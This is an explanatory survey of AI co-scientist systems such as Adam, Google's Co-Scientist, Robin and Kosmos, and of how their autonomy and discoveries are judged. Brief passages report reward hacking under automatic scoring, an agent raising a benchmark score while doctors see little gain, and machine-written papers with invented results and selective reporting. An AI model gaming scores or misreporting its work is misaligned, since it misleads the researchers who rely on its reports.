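# How far current AI co-scientist systems are from autonomous scientific discovery

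## What AI co-scientist systems are and what autonomy would mean

AI co-scientist systems are built from large language models and carry out parts of scientific research: proposing hypotheses, running experiments on a computer, analysing data, and writing and reviewing papers. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it produces only text, so it can do research only after engineers connect it to tools and run it repeatedly.

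The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that makes this connection. It gives the model tools, files and a memory, and it controls what happens next. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), a test of research honesty, describes the cycle that existing systems share. The model writes its reasoning and requests an action, such as running code. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model then requests another action based on that output. The basic agent in the test can execute code, read and write files, use a command line, draw charts and write a report. Its loop ends when the model issues the command "done" or "quit".

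A research agent is a language model that plans and acts over many such steps to do research. A run is one complete attempt at a task, with its full log. A run's artifacts are the code, data, logs and drafts it leaves behind. They are worth distinguishing from the final report, because the report does not always match them.

A co-scientist system consists of one or more research agents arranged to do several parts of the work. Often one agent searches the literature, another writes code and another criticises the result, and all of them may be copies of the same model under different instructions. A critic that starts afresh does not inherit the assumptions of the agent that did the work. How much this structure helps is unsettled. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report that they spent months building research tools with approval steps and close supervision,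 then dropped nearly all of it. They gave off-the-shelf agents a scope, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep working, and got more in a day than their supervised tools had ever produced. They had checked only part of that output when they published it.

### The stages of research

A research project has roughly seven stages, and researchers often return to earlier ones. The scientist first chooses a question, guided by a sense of what matters. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts picking questions that are important "rather than merely tractable" among the things people still do better than machines. The scientist then forms a hypothesis, drawing on knowledge of the field and hunches about what is plausible. The next stage is design, which means deciding what observation would show whether the hypothesis is right, and which existing method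 or result, the baseline, a new one has to beat.

Execution can mean running code or working in a wet lab, which handles physical materials such as cells and chemicals. In a wet lab, a person contributes manual skill and notices when an instrument malfunctions. During analysis, the scientist has to decide whether a surprising number is a finding or an error. King lists a related ability, telling a failed theory from a failed experiment, among those that machines would need for higher autonomy. The writer of the paper has to claim no more than the evidence supports and remains accountable for it afterwards. In review, outside experts look for errors and for earlier work that already contains the result.

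Some stages of research are much easier to check than others. Code either runs or fails, and a program can compare a prediction with held-out data. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) find that checks are strongest for coding and execution and weakest near the start and end of the research process, where someone must decide what is worth studying and whether a result is real. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis is true when it is proposed, so developers use novelty ratings instead. Ding and colleagues describe two studies by Si and colleagues in which expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but ideas with high ratings did not hold up once people carried them out.

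This difference separates verifiable tasks, in which a program can score or check the result, from open-ended ones. An open-ended task has no automatic score, and the researcher must first decide what would count as an answer.

### From BACON to language models

Attempts to automate parts of research began about half a century before today's systems. DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. BACON, which *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates to 1978, searched tables of measurements for equations. It used rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios or products that stay constant, and rediscovered the forms of known physical laws. Douglas Lenat's AM, from the mid-1970s, generated mathematical concepts and conjectures, and its successor Eurisko extended the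 method to other areas, including microchip design. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues point out in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) that most such programs did not design or carry out their own experiments, or feed results back into their models. BACON, for example, used data that an experimenter typed in or a simulation supplied.

Adam, a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University, closed that loop. The project's first work, reported in 2004, dealt with a part of yeast metabolism whose genes biologists already knew. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland, Oliver and colleagues, 2009) reported new results on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe to be active in baker's yeast but for which they had not found the gene. Adam's software looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and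 proposed these as candidates. The robot then grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve were new and had statistical support from the experiments. Another six already had strong evidence in the published literature, but Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. One conclusion was probably wrong. Adam inferred from a change in growth that a gene encodes a certain enzyme, but the gene also helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same change. Sparkes and colleagues note that Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation. People found these problems by searching the literature, and they confirmed three of the gene assignments by purifying the proteins and testing them directly.

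Beforehand, people had also written the software for each step and the logical model of yeast metabolism, which covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. According to a University of Cambridge press release, *Rusty C3PO* (2009), Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped to build that model, designed the basic format of the experiments and later worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. King and colleagues called the machine "brittle" and advised keeping a technician nearby. Responding to Ada Lovelace's objection that a computer cannot originate anything, they conceded that Adam's knowledge was "of a modest kind" but insisted that it was not trivial. Unlike many later systems, Adam recorded every hypothesis, measurement and inference in a formal language, so anyone could trace a conclusion back to the data.

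Language models removed the need to write such a model of the subject by hand. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues connected a language model to web search, code execution and laboratory hardware in a chemistry system named Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's later Co-Scientist. Sakana AI's AI Scientist followed in 2024 and produced complete machine-learning papers. Google's system produced biomedical hypotheses. Gusev and Bernal Neira see the same pattern in most of this work, starting with Adam, in which the machine generates the results but people build the loop around it in advance. The recent runs with little more than a prompt, including their own, are starting to break that pattern.

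### Ability, autonomy and truth

Claims about these systems often conflate whether a system can do each step of research, whether it can do all the steps without help, and whether the result is new and true. A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. King thinks machines can already do the individual steps and that the remaining difficulty is joining them up. Adam ran whole research cycles alone, but biologists had already identified some of the genes it investigated. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, produced by its agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force, but people had posed that problem long before. By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a semi-automatic screening of 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders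 examined 200 of them and found that 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

The most common scale of autonomy, which Ding and colleagues credit to Zheng and colleagues, has three levels: tool, analyst and scientist. A tool does what a person asks, under constant supervision. An analyst carries out a series of steps on its own, while a person sets the question and judges the answer. A scientist does all of the research itself. King divides the same range into more levels, based on what people still have to do.

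| King's level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Calculations and searches on request | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks, possibly including hypotheses | Select, approve and pass on information throughout |
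| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions and follows them through to conclusions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

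King stresses that autonomy is separate from reliability and significance, so a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work.

Autonomy labels need care because different scales rate systems differently. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks a system by the outermost feedback loop it can reliably close without a person, and a system that learns only from digital evidence can get no higher than the second of four levels. Ding and colleagues put Sakana's AI Scientist, which works entirely on a computer, one step below the top of their own scale. People also disagree when using the same scale. When a second reader classified ten systems for Ding and colleagues from abstracts alone, the two readers agreed on the autonomy level of only five.

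Ding and colleagues also looked at what drives the loop in the nine systems they had classed as closed-loop. Seven used an internal score or a similar mechanical signal, and for another the developers only asserted that a loop existed. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that contains no language model, used an outside check, in which a physical measurement determined the next experiment.

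It is more informative to ask concrete questions about a claimed discovery:

- Who chose the problem? Google's system, as *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) points out, starts from a research goal that a scientist has written. A well-chosen goal can already contain a good part of the discovery.
- Who picked among the outputs? If a system lists a hundred candidates and an expert pursues one, the expert's judgment is part of the result. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 16 came with an account of how their developers selected results.
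- Who ran the experiment? A skilled technician may repair a vague or faulty plan without anyone recording it.
- Who checked it, and against what? An agent's self-review, meaning its assessment of its own work before it reports, is weaker evidence than an independent measurement or a machine-checked proof. The check should also cover earlier publications. Developers reported any method for verifying novelty for just 9 of the 24 systems.
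- How many attempts failed? One success in three tries and one in three hundred can look identical in a press release. The developers of 20 systems released code, but only 9 released the random seeds or execution logs that would help an outsider to reconstruct what happened.

### Three ways of testing

These questions suit a single claim, but to measure what a system can do in general, researchers use automatic scoring, blind peer review or detailed grading by experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares these three methods.

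Automatic scoring is objective, takes little effort and is easy to repeat. MLE-bench, for example, enters agents in 75 past machine-learning competitions and compares their scores with those of human entrants. The best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, so the method tracks progress well. But it only works where someone has already reduced success to a number, which excludes open-ended research. It is also prone to reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

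Blind peer review can assess open-ended work. A developer submits a machine-written paper to a conference, and reviewers judge it by the same standards as any other. But the verdict depends heavily on who reviews it. Unusually good evidence of this comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers have twice sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees.

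Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that reviewers of the paper agreed on, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation that leniency didn't explain. The reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers showed no correlation with their citations (0.05, with an error of about the same size), although the scores of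 rejected papers showed some.

The 2021 repeat was larger and had similar results. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

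At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one of two committees had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted five machine-written papers of that standard, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.851⁵, or about 55%. Generating papers costs little, and as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Acceptance also does not show that the result is correct. NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to verify every line, and in the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, mostly from before language models, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript.

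Kirgis and colleagues propose expert grading as a remedy. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The agent cannot look the answer up, and the graders have spent months on the same question, so they are hard to fool with an answer that only looks plausible. However, the graders know that a machine wrote the answer, and they may prefer their own approach. A larger drawback is that each grading takes an expert days, and Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two research questions.

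## Google's Co-Scientist: machine hypotheses, human selection

Co-Scientist is a system that Google built on its Gemini language models to propose research hypotheses. A scientist describes a problem, and the system generates and compares ideas, then returns a ranked list with suggested experiments. Google first described it in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on three biomedical problems, in which biologists ran all the experiments. According to Nature Asia's (2026) introduction to this paper and one on Robin, a system that also analyses experimental data, both teams expect that a scientist will always be involved.

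The tested version runs on Gemini 2.0, so the results below are a poor guide to what newer models could do in the same harness.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

The scientist writes the goal in ordinary language. It can be a sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and can include constraints such as the techniques available in the laboratory. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a list of criteria for judging ideas. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A supervisor agent then assigns tasks to several specialised agents, which all run on Gemini with different instructions.

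The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and builds hypotheses on the summary. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for chains of intermediate assumptions that, if true, would together lead to a discovery.

The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. Its first review is quick, uses no outside sources and discards obviously flawed ideas. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search. In deep verification, a further check, the agent splits a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and judges each one in isolation. If one is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision could fix the problem. The agent can also describe a proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to find where it might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this last method assumes language models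 have learned enough about how the world works to predict scientific phenomena.

The reflection agent's novelty ratings depend heavily on access to a search engine. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. But the system relies on open-access literature, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall, and it rarely finds reports of failed experiments because scientists seldom publish them.

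The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, with help from a proximity agent that groups similar ones. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones by combining them, simplifying them, filling gaps in their reasoning or deliberately departing from them. It never overwrites an existing hypothesis, so each revision is ranked separately from the original.

Finally, the meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a drug against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Suppose nine out of ten reviews include the criticism that a candidate can't get from the blood into the brain. The meta-review agent then adds an instruction for the reflection agent to check this every time. This learning consists only of additions to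 the prompts, and the underlying model does not change. At the end, the meta-review agent also writes an overview of the best hypotheses for the scientist.

People can refine the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own ideas in the competition at any point. On King's scale this puts Co-Scientist at about Level 2, where the system links several tasks and people select and approve along the way.

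Outsiders cannot rerun the published studies exactly, because Google has released the prompts and pseudocode but not the full source code. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced access for individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

### What the tournament measures

The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each pair. It compares top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns, which makes it less likely to favour one because of the order in which it reads them. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison. The system uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, a method devised for chess.

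The standard Elo method first predicts a player's score from the difference in ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and E is the expected score, which lies between 0 and 1. After the match the rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far one match can move the rating. Gottweis and colleagues give every new hypothesis a rating of 1200 but do not give the formula or K in their main paper. The example below assumes the chess formula and a K of 32, a common choice.

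Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with an established one rated 1400. D is 200, so the new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while the established hypothesis falls to 1376. If it loses, it drops about a third as far, by 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, to 1192, and the established hypothesis rises to 1408.

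The winner of each match gains exactly as many rating points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. Even a tournament in which every hypothesis was false would produce a highly rated leader. The rating measures how often a language model preferred one piece of text to others in the same pool. The system could also get better at winning debates without getting closer to the truth, since the meta-review agent passes the criticisms that come up in debates to the other agents.

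Gottweis and colleagues analysed tournaments for 203 research goals and found that hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones, and that ratings showed no sign of levelling off. They describe this as an improvement in quality, but acknowledge that the ratings do not rest on any independent ground truth. The result shows that the model's judgments favour the later hypotheses, as one would hope if refinement helps.

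Other measurements indicate how well the agents recognise a correct answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the reflection agent with search reached an AUC of 0.651 (using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model). Given one right and one wrong answer, it would therefore score the right one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Open research questions have no answer key, so nobody can calculate the same figure for them.

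The comparison with human experts was small, with 15 difficult research goals written by seven biomedical researchers. In the tournament on those goals, Co-Scientist eventually scored well above five ordinary language models, although two of them, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with far less computation. For 11 of the goals, the experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three of the other models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced which output.

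Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the four systems, at 2.36. Random ranking would give 2.5, and the other three systems must have averaged about 2.55. Over 11 goals, Co-Scientist's lead over chance adds up to one and a half places. If the experts had ranked at random, any given system would have done at least this well more than a third of the time. The experts also gave Co-Scientist's ideas the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

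Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences were in line with the Elo ratings, and four language models acting as judges also ranked Co-Scientist first. However, a large lead in Elo corresponded to a barely detectable lead in the experts' preferences. The researchers say that reliable conclusions would need further studies.

### Leukaemia: from 2,300 drugs to four

Laboratory experiments are better evidence than either kind of rating. In the first set, researchers looked for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. They ran two rounds for single drugs. In the second, they asked the system for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of activity against AML, and they withheld expert feedback and data on which genes cancer cells depend on.

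| Stage | First round | Second round | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | 2,300 approved drugs, 34 cancer types | Drugs with no earlier evidence in AML | Researchers |
| Ranked candidates | 30 shown to oncologists | A list of unstated length | Co-Scientist |
| Chosen for testing | 5 | 3 | Human experts |
| Inhibited leukaemia cells | 3 | 1 | Experiment |

Co-Scientist screened 2,300 drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) by searching the published literature, not by testing them in a laboratory. Oncologists then chose five of its 30 leading suggestions, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways and have some known connection to the biology of AML. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited AML cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

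Binimetinib gave the most striking result. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar produced half of the maximum effect, while the non-leukaemia control cells needed much more. But the drug had already been tested against AML in a phase II trial, which found limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist's new contribution was a proposal to use it earlier, in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy, which the cell experiments did not test.

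The second round was a harder test of originality, meant to show what the system could propose "without oversight" (Gottweis and colleagues), although experts still chose the three candidates for laboratory testing. One of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Researchers had already studied this protein in AML, and Co-Scientist's own review included this fact and rated the idea's novelty as moderate. KIRA6 is an experimental compound, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing approved drugs attractive.

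KIRA6's effect varied widely between leukaemia cell lines. In KG-1a, it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in the control cells, and the paper emphasises this 18-fold difference. The figure for a second line was 144, close to the control. For the other two it was 870 and 1,750, so the drug was five to ten times less potent against them than against the control. It was clearly selective in only one of the four lines. The published curves for the two unsuccessful drugs cover only MOLM-13, the line that responded least to KIRA6, so they may not be a fair test of those drugs.

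Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, most had a stronger effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

The paper gives no baseline for judging whether four successes from eight drugs is high. The oncologists might have done as well choosing from the list of 2,300 without Co-Scientist, and a random sample of drugs might also have included some that harm leukaemia cells in a dish. Testing drugs chosen in these two ways would have measured the system's contribution. The saving in time is easier to see, since in the combination study a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and experts needed about three hours to review the results. Gottweis and colleagues present the experiments as a first check on viability and warn that success in cells does not imply success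 in patients.

### Liver fibrosis: three targets, two hits

In the second study, researchers at Stanford looked for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to liver failure. They asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes might drive the disease. Epigenetic changes alter the chemical marks and packaging that control which genes are active, without changing the DNA sequence.

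The paper does not give the number of targets that Co-Scientist considered. Experts chose three of the top-ranked targets, and the system identified drugs that act on them. The Stanford group then tested the drugs on hepatic organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the three reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which is already approved as a cancer treatment.

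Researchers again set the question, made the final selection and ran the experiments. Critics also disputed the novelty. In *New Scientist*'s March 2025 coverage of the work, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics said that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If so, the organoid results still support the hypothesis, but the system's contribution was closer to retrieving a good idea than to generating a new one. The same doubt applies to binimetinib.

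### Bacterial gene transfer: was the answer already in print?

In the third study, unusually, the researchers already had the answer when they consulted Co-Scientist. The study concerned how genes, including those for antibiotic resistance, spread between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, typically have a head that carries DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA into it. Each type of tail can attach only to certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can use phages to travel to new cells. One family of these, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), has genes for a head but not a tail.

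José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that cf-PICI heads can leave a cell without tails and attach to tails from various phages outside it. The resulting hybrid particles can enter bacteria that the original phage could not infect.

Before this work had completed peer review, the group gave Co-Scientist the question and a short background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range, which matched the group's main finding. Penadés asked Google whether it had had access to his unpublished work, and the company said it had not.

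*New Scientist* then objected that the researchers had given Co-Scientist their own 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. Penadés agreed that everything was already in print "in different bits" but said the system had put the pieces together.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, because the group knew its own 2023 paper but had still assumed that an island could use tails only from a phage in the same cell. The published account does not show whether Co-Scientist considered and rejected this assumption or never took it into account. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

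Even so, the remaining step was short. The 2023 paper had described the borrowed tails, the question raised the puzzle of many host species, and borrowing from more kinds of phage is a natural way to connect the two. The people who wrote the question also knew that it had an answer and what background was relevant, which researchers seldom know at the start of a project. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings in a way that specialists had missed. It is weaker evidence that the system could have made the discovery, because only the experiments distinguished the correct hypothesis from the others on the list. A single question also can't establish a success rate.

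### The 2026 extension: experiments and papers

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes a later extension of Co-Scientist that does more of the research itself, including planning experiments, working with laboratory equipment and writing papers. According to the technology site TechFeed, which summarised an article in The Decoder, people led the work in materials science, shared it with the system in biology, and only set up the project in computer science.

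The materials work used a furnace that deposits thin layers from hot gas. One aim was to make an MXene, a material only a few atoms thick, without the hazardous etching normally required. Co-Scientist designed a safer route, and after 25 rounds of human feedback the furnace produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the target. Schmidgall notes that only further experiments can confirm its atomic structure.

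The system also adapted recipes for three single-layer semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment, and all three grew at the first attempt. TechFeed reports that writing a recipe took minutes instead of days, but people still loaded the samples by hand, and the crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes. Schmidgall did not know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that language models in general can draw on what scientists have written down but lack the practical skill that comes from years of trial and error. The 25 rounds of feedback may have supplied some of that skill.

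Co-Scientist predicted the patterns that colonies of engineered *E. coli* form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished measurements on three of four shape features. The system interpolated between conditions it had already seen, and the researchers acknowledge that it did not extend to new biological systems.

The computer science project was the most autonomous, and its results show how far an automatic score can diverge from expert opinion. Co-Scientist designed Agent_H, a medical question-answering agent that classifies a question, generates many candidate answers in parallel and refines them. Agent_H outscored six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. But when three doctors compared its answers blind with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, they rated Agent_H significantly better in only one of nine categories,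 a lower risk of harm.

That category matters a great deal in medicine. But with nine independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, unless the researchers corrected for this. An automatic grader's scores also agreed poorly with the doctors' judgments. An agent that optimizes a design for such scores, as Co-Scientist did here, could therefore raise them while doctors hardly notice an improvement.

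Schmidgall also tested the system's papers for invented results and plagiarism. To guard against invented results, the extension's training signal penalises fabrication and plagiarism, and a separate module compares the numbers in a draft with the logs of the code that should have produced them. Thirty experts wrote 450 blind reviews of 150 machine-written papers. According to TechFeed, they found invented main results in 4% of the full system's papers, compared with 46% without these two defences and 90% for a competing system. Passages close to plagiarism appeared in 16% of the full system's papers and 60% of the competitor's.

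The numbers improved greatly because they were checked against the record of what the code did. Descriptions of methods are harder to check this way. Schmidgall acknowledges that the methods described in a paper sometimes differ from the code, and that the system still tends to report favourable results selectively. A reader with only the finished paper would be unlikely to notice either fault.

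## Robin and Kosmos: agents that analyse biomedical data

The original Co-Scientist only proposed hypotheses, and biologists analysed the experimental data. Robin, from the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the data and uses the results to propose the next experiments. FutureHouse released a preprint in May 2025, and *Nature* published the final version a year later, on the same day as Google's paper.

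### Robin's loop

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe three specialised agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes detailed ones and Finch analyses data. The user enters the name of a disease, and the work then goes as follows:

1. Robin poses general questions about the disease, Crow answers them from the literature, and Robin lists ten mechanisms that might cause it.
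2. For each mechanism, Crow reports on an assay, a laboratory test in cells that could show whether a drug helps. A language model compares the reports in pairs, and Robin adopts the top-ranked assay.
3. After another literature search, Robin proposes 30 drugs. Falcon evaluates each one, and a second tournament ranks them.
4. People pick drugs from the top of the list, run the assay and upload the data, along with a prompt naming the type of analysis they want.
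5. Finch writes and runs the analysis code. Its choices vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten independent analyses and look for a consensus.
6. Robin suggests follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs, and the cycle repeats until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

The original version of Robin could choose when to use each tool. It almost always used them in the same order, so the developers replaced these choices with a fixed program.

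The tournament judge is a Claude model that imitates experts' preferences. Specialists compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and a Gemini model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. The judge was also more consistent than the experts, making the same choice 88% of the time when shown the same pair twice, compared with 61% for the experts. As with Co-Scientist's ratings, though, these results don't show that the top-ranked drugs work.

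### Ripasudil for macular degeneration

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin proposed boosting phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf material, in the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells behind the retina clears debris from the light-sensing cells.

The researchers first tested five of Robin's top-ranked suggestions. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they would engulf in the eye. The researchers instead used commercial beads that light up inside a cell's digestive compartment, because these were available. The assay still measures engulfing, but it resembles the disease less closely.

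One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers measured gene activity in treated cells, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. This makes the pump a possible drug target, although the experiment does not show that the pump contributes to the increase in phagocytosis.

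Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, had a stronger effect than Y-27632. But the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the comparison does not show which is more potent. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

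People working with Robin changed the assay, chose the doses, and matched the raw gene sequences to the human genome before Finch started. They also had to turn Robin's outlines of experiments into usable protocols. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, understates their role by saying that they only had to name diseases and run the experiments. Ghareeb and colleagues also say that Finch depends heavily on prompts written by specialists.

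FutureHouse described Robin more modestly in *Nature* than in the preprint. The preprint claimed to automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and announced a new treatment. The *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reproduces, limits the claim to "hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology" and refers only to promising candidates.

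A scientist checked Finch by analysing the same raw data. Both analyses found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, but in the preprint Finch's estimate was 7.5-fold and the scientist's was 1.75-fold. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, which is true only of the direction of the effect. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the scientist also subtracted a background signal. They say this signal was minimal, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the estimates. BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop*, a summary of the later work, gives a figure of about 1.89, which is much closer to the scientist's result.

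A 75% increase may still be useful, but a company deciding whether to develop the drug would see it very differently from a 650% increase.

The first experiments used a laboratory cell line. A later paper, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), reports further validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. According to BestHub, ripasudil showed no visible toxicity in these cells, and a second drug, KL001, also increased phagocytosis. The treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

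The proposal was new in a narrow sense. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had suggested ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Robin's literature search had also found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect this effect to the dry form and pick a drug of the same class that doctors already use in the eye.

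In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed comments that the idea was "obvious in retrospect" as a sign that people believed it. The researchers did not claim a bold conceptual leap, and most parts of the idea had already been published, as with Co-Scientist's bacterial hypothesis.

### Kosmos: twelve hours of analysis

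Robin's agents share little information, which limits how far they can pursue a question. Many of the same researchers later built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limited sharing with a "world model", a structured record of what the agents have found so far.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds a summary of each result to a record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and 20 cycles. On average, the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code per run, nearly ten times as much code as Robin. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

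Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about four months for the same work. They assume 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses, or roughly 700 hours in total. Collaborating academic groups estimated that they would have needed 6.1 months on average to produce the findings themselves. An expert might have skipped most of the papers, and neither figure is much evidence of quality.

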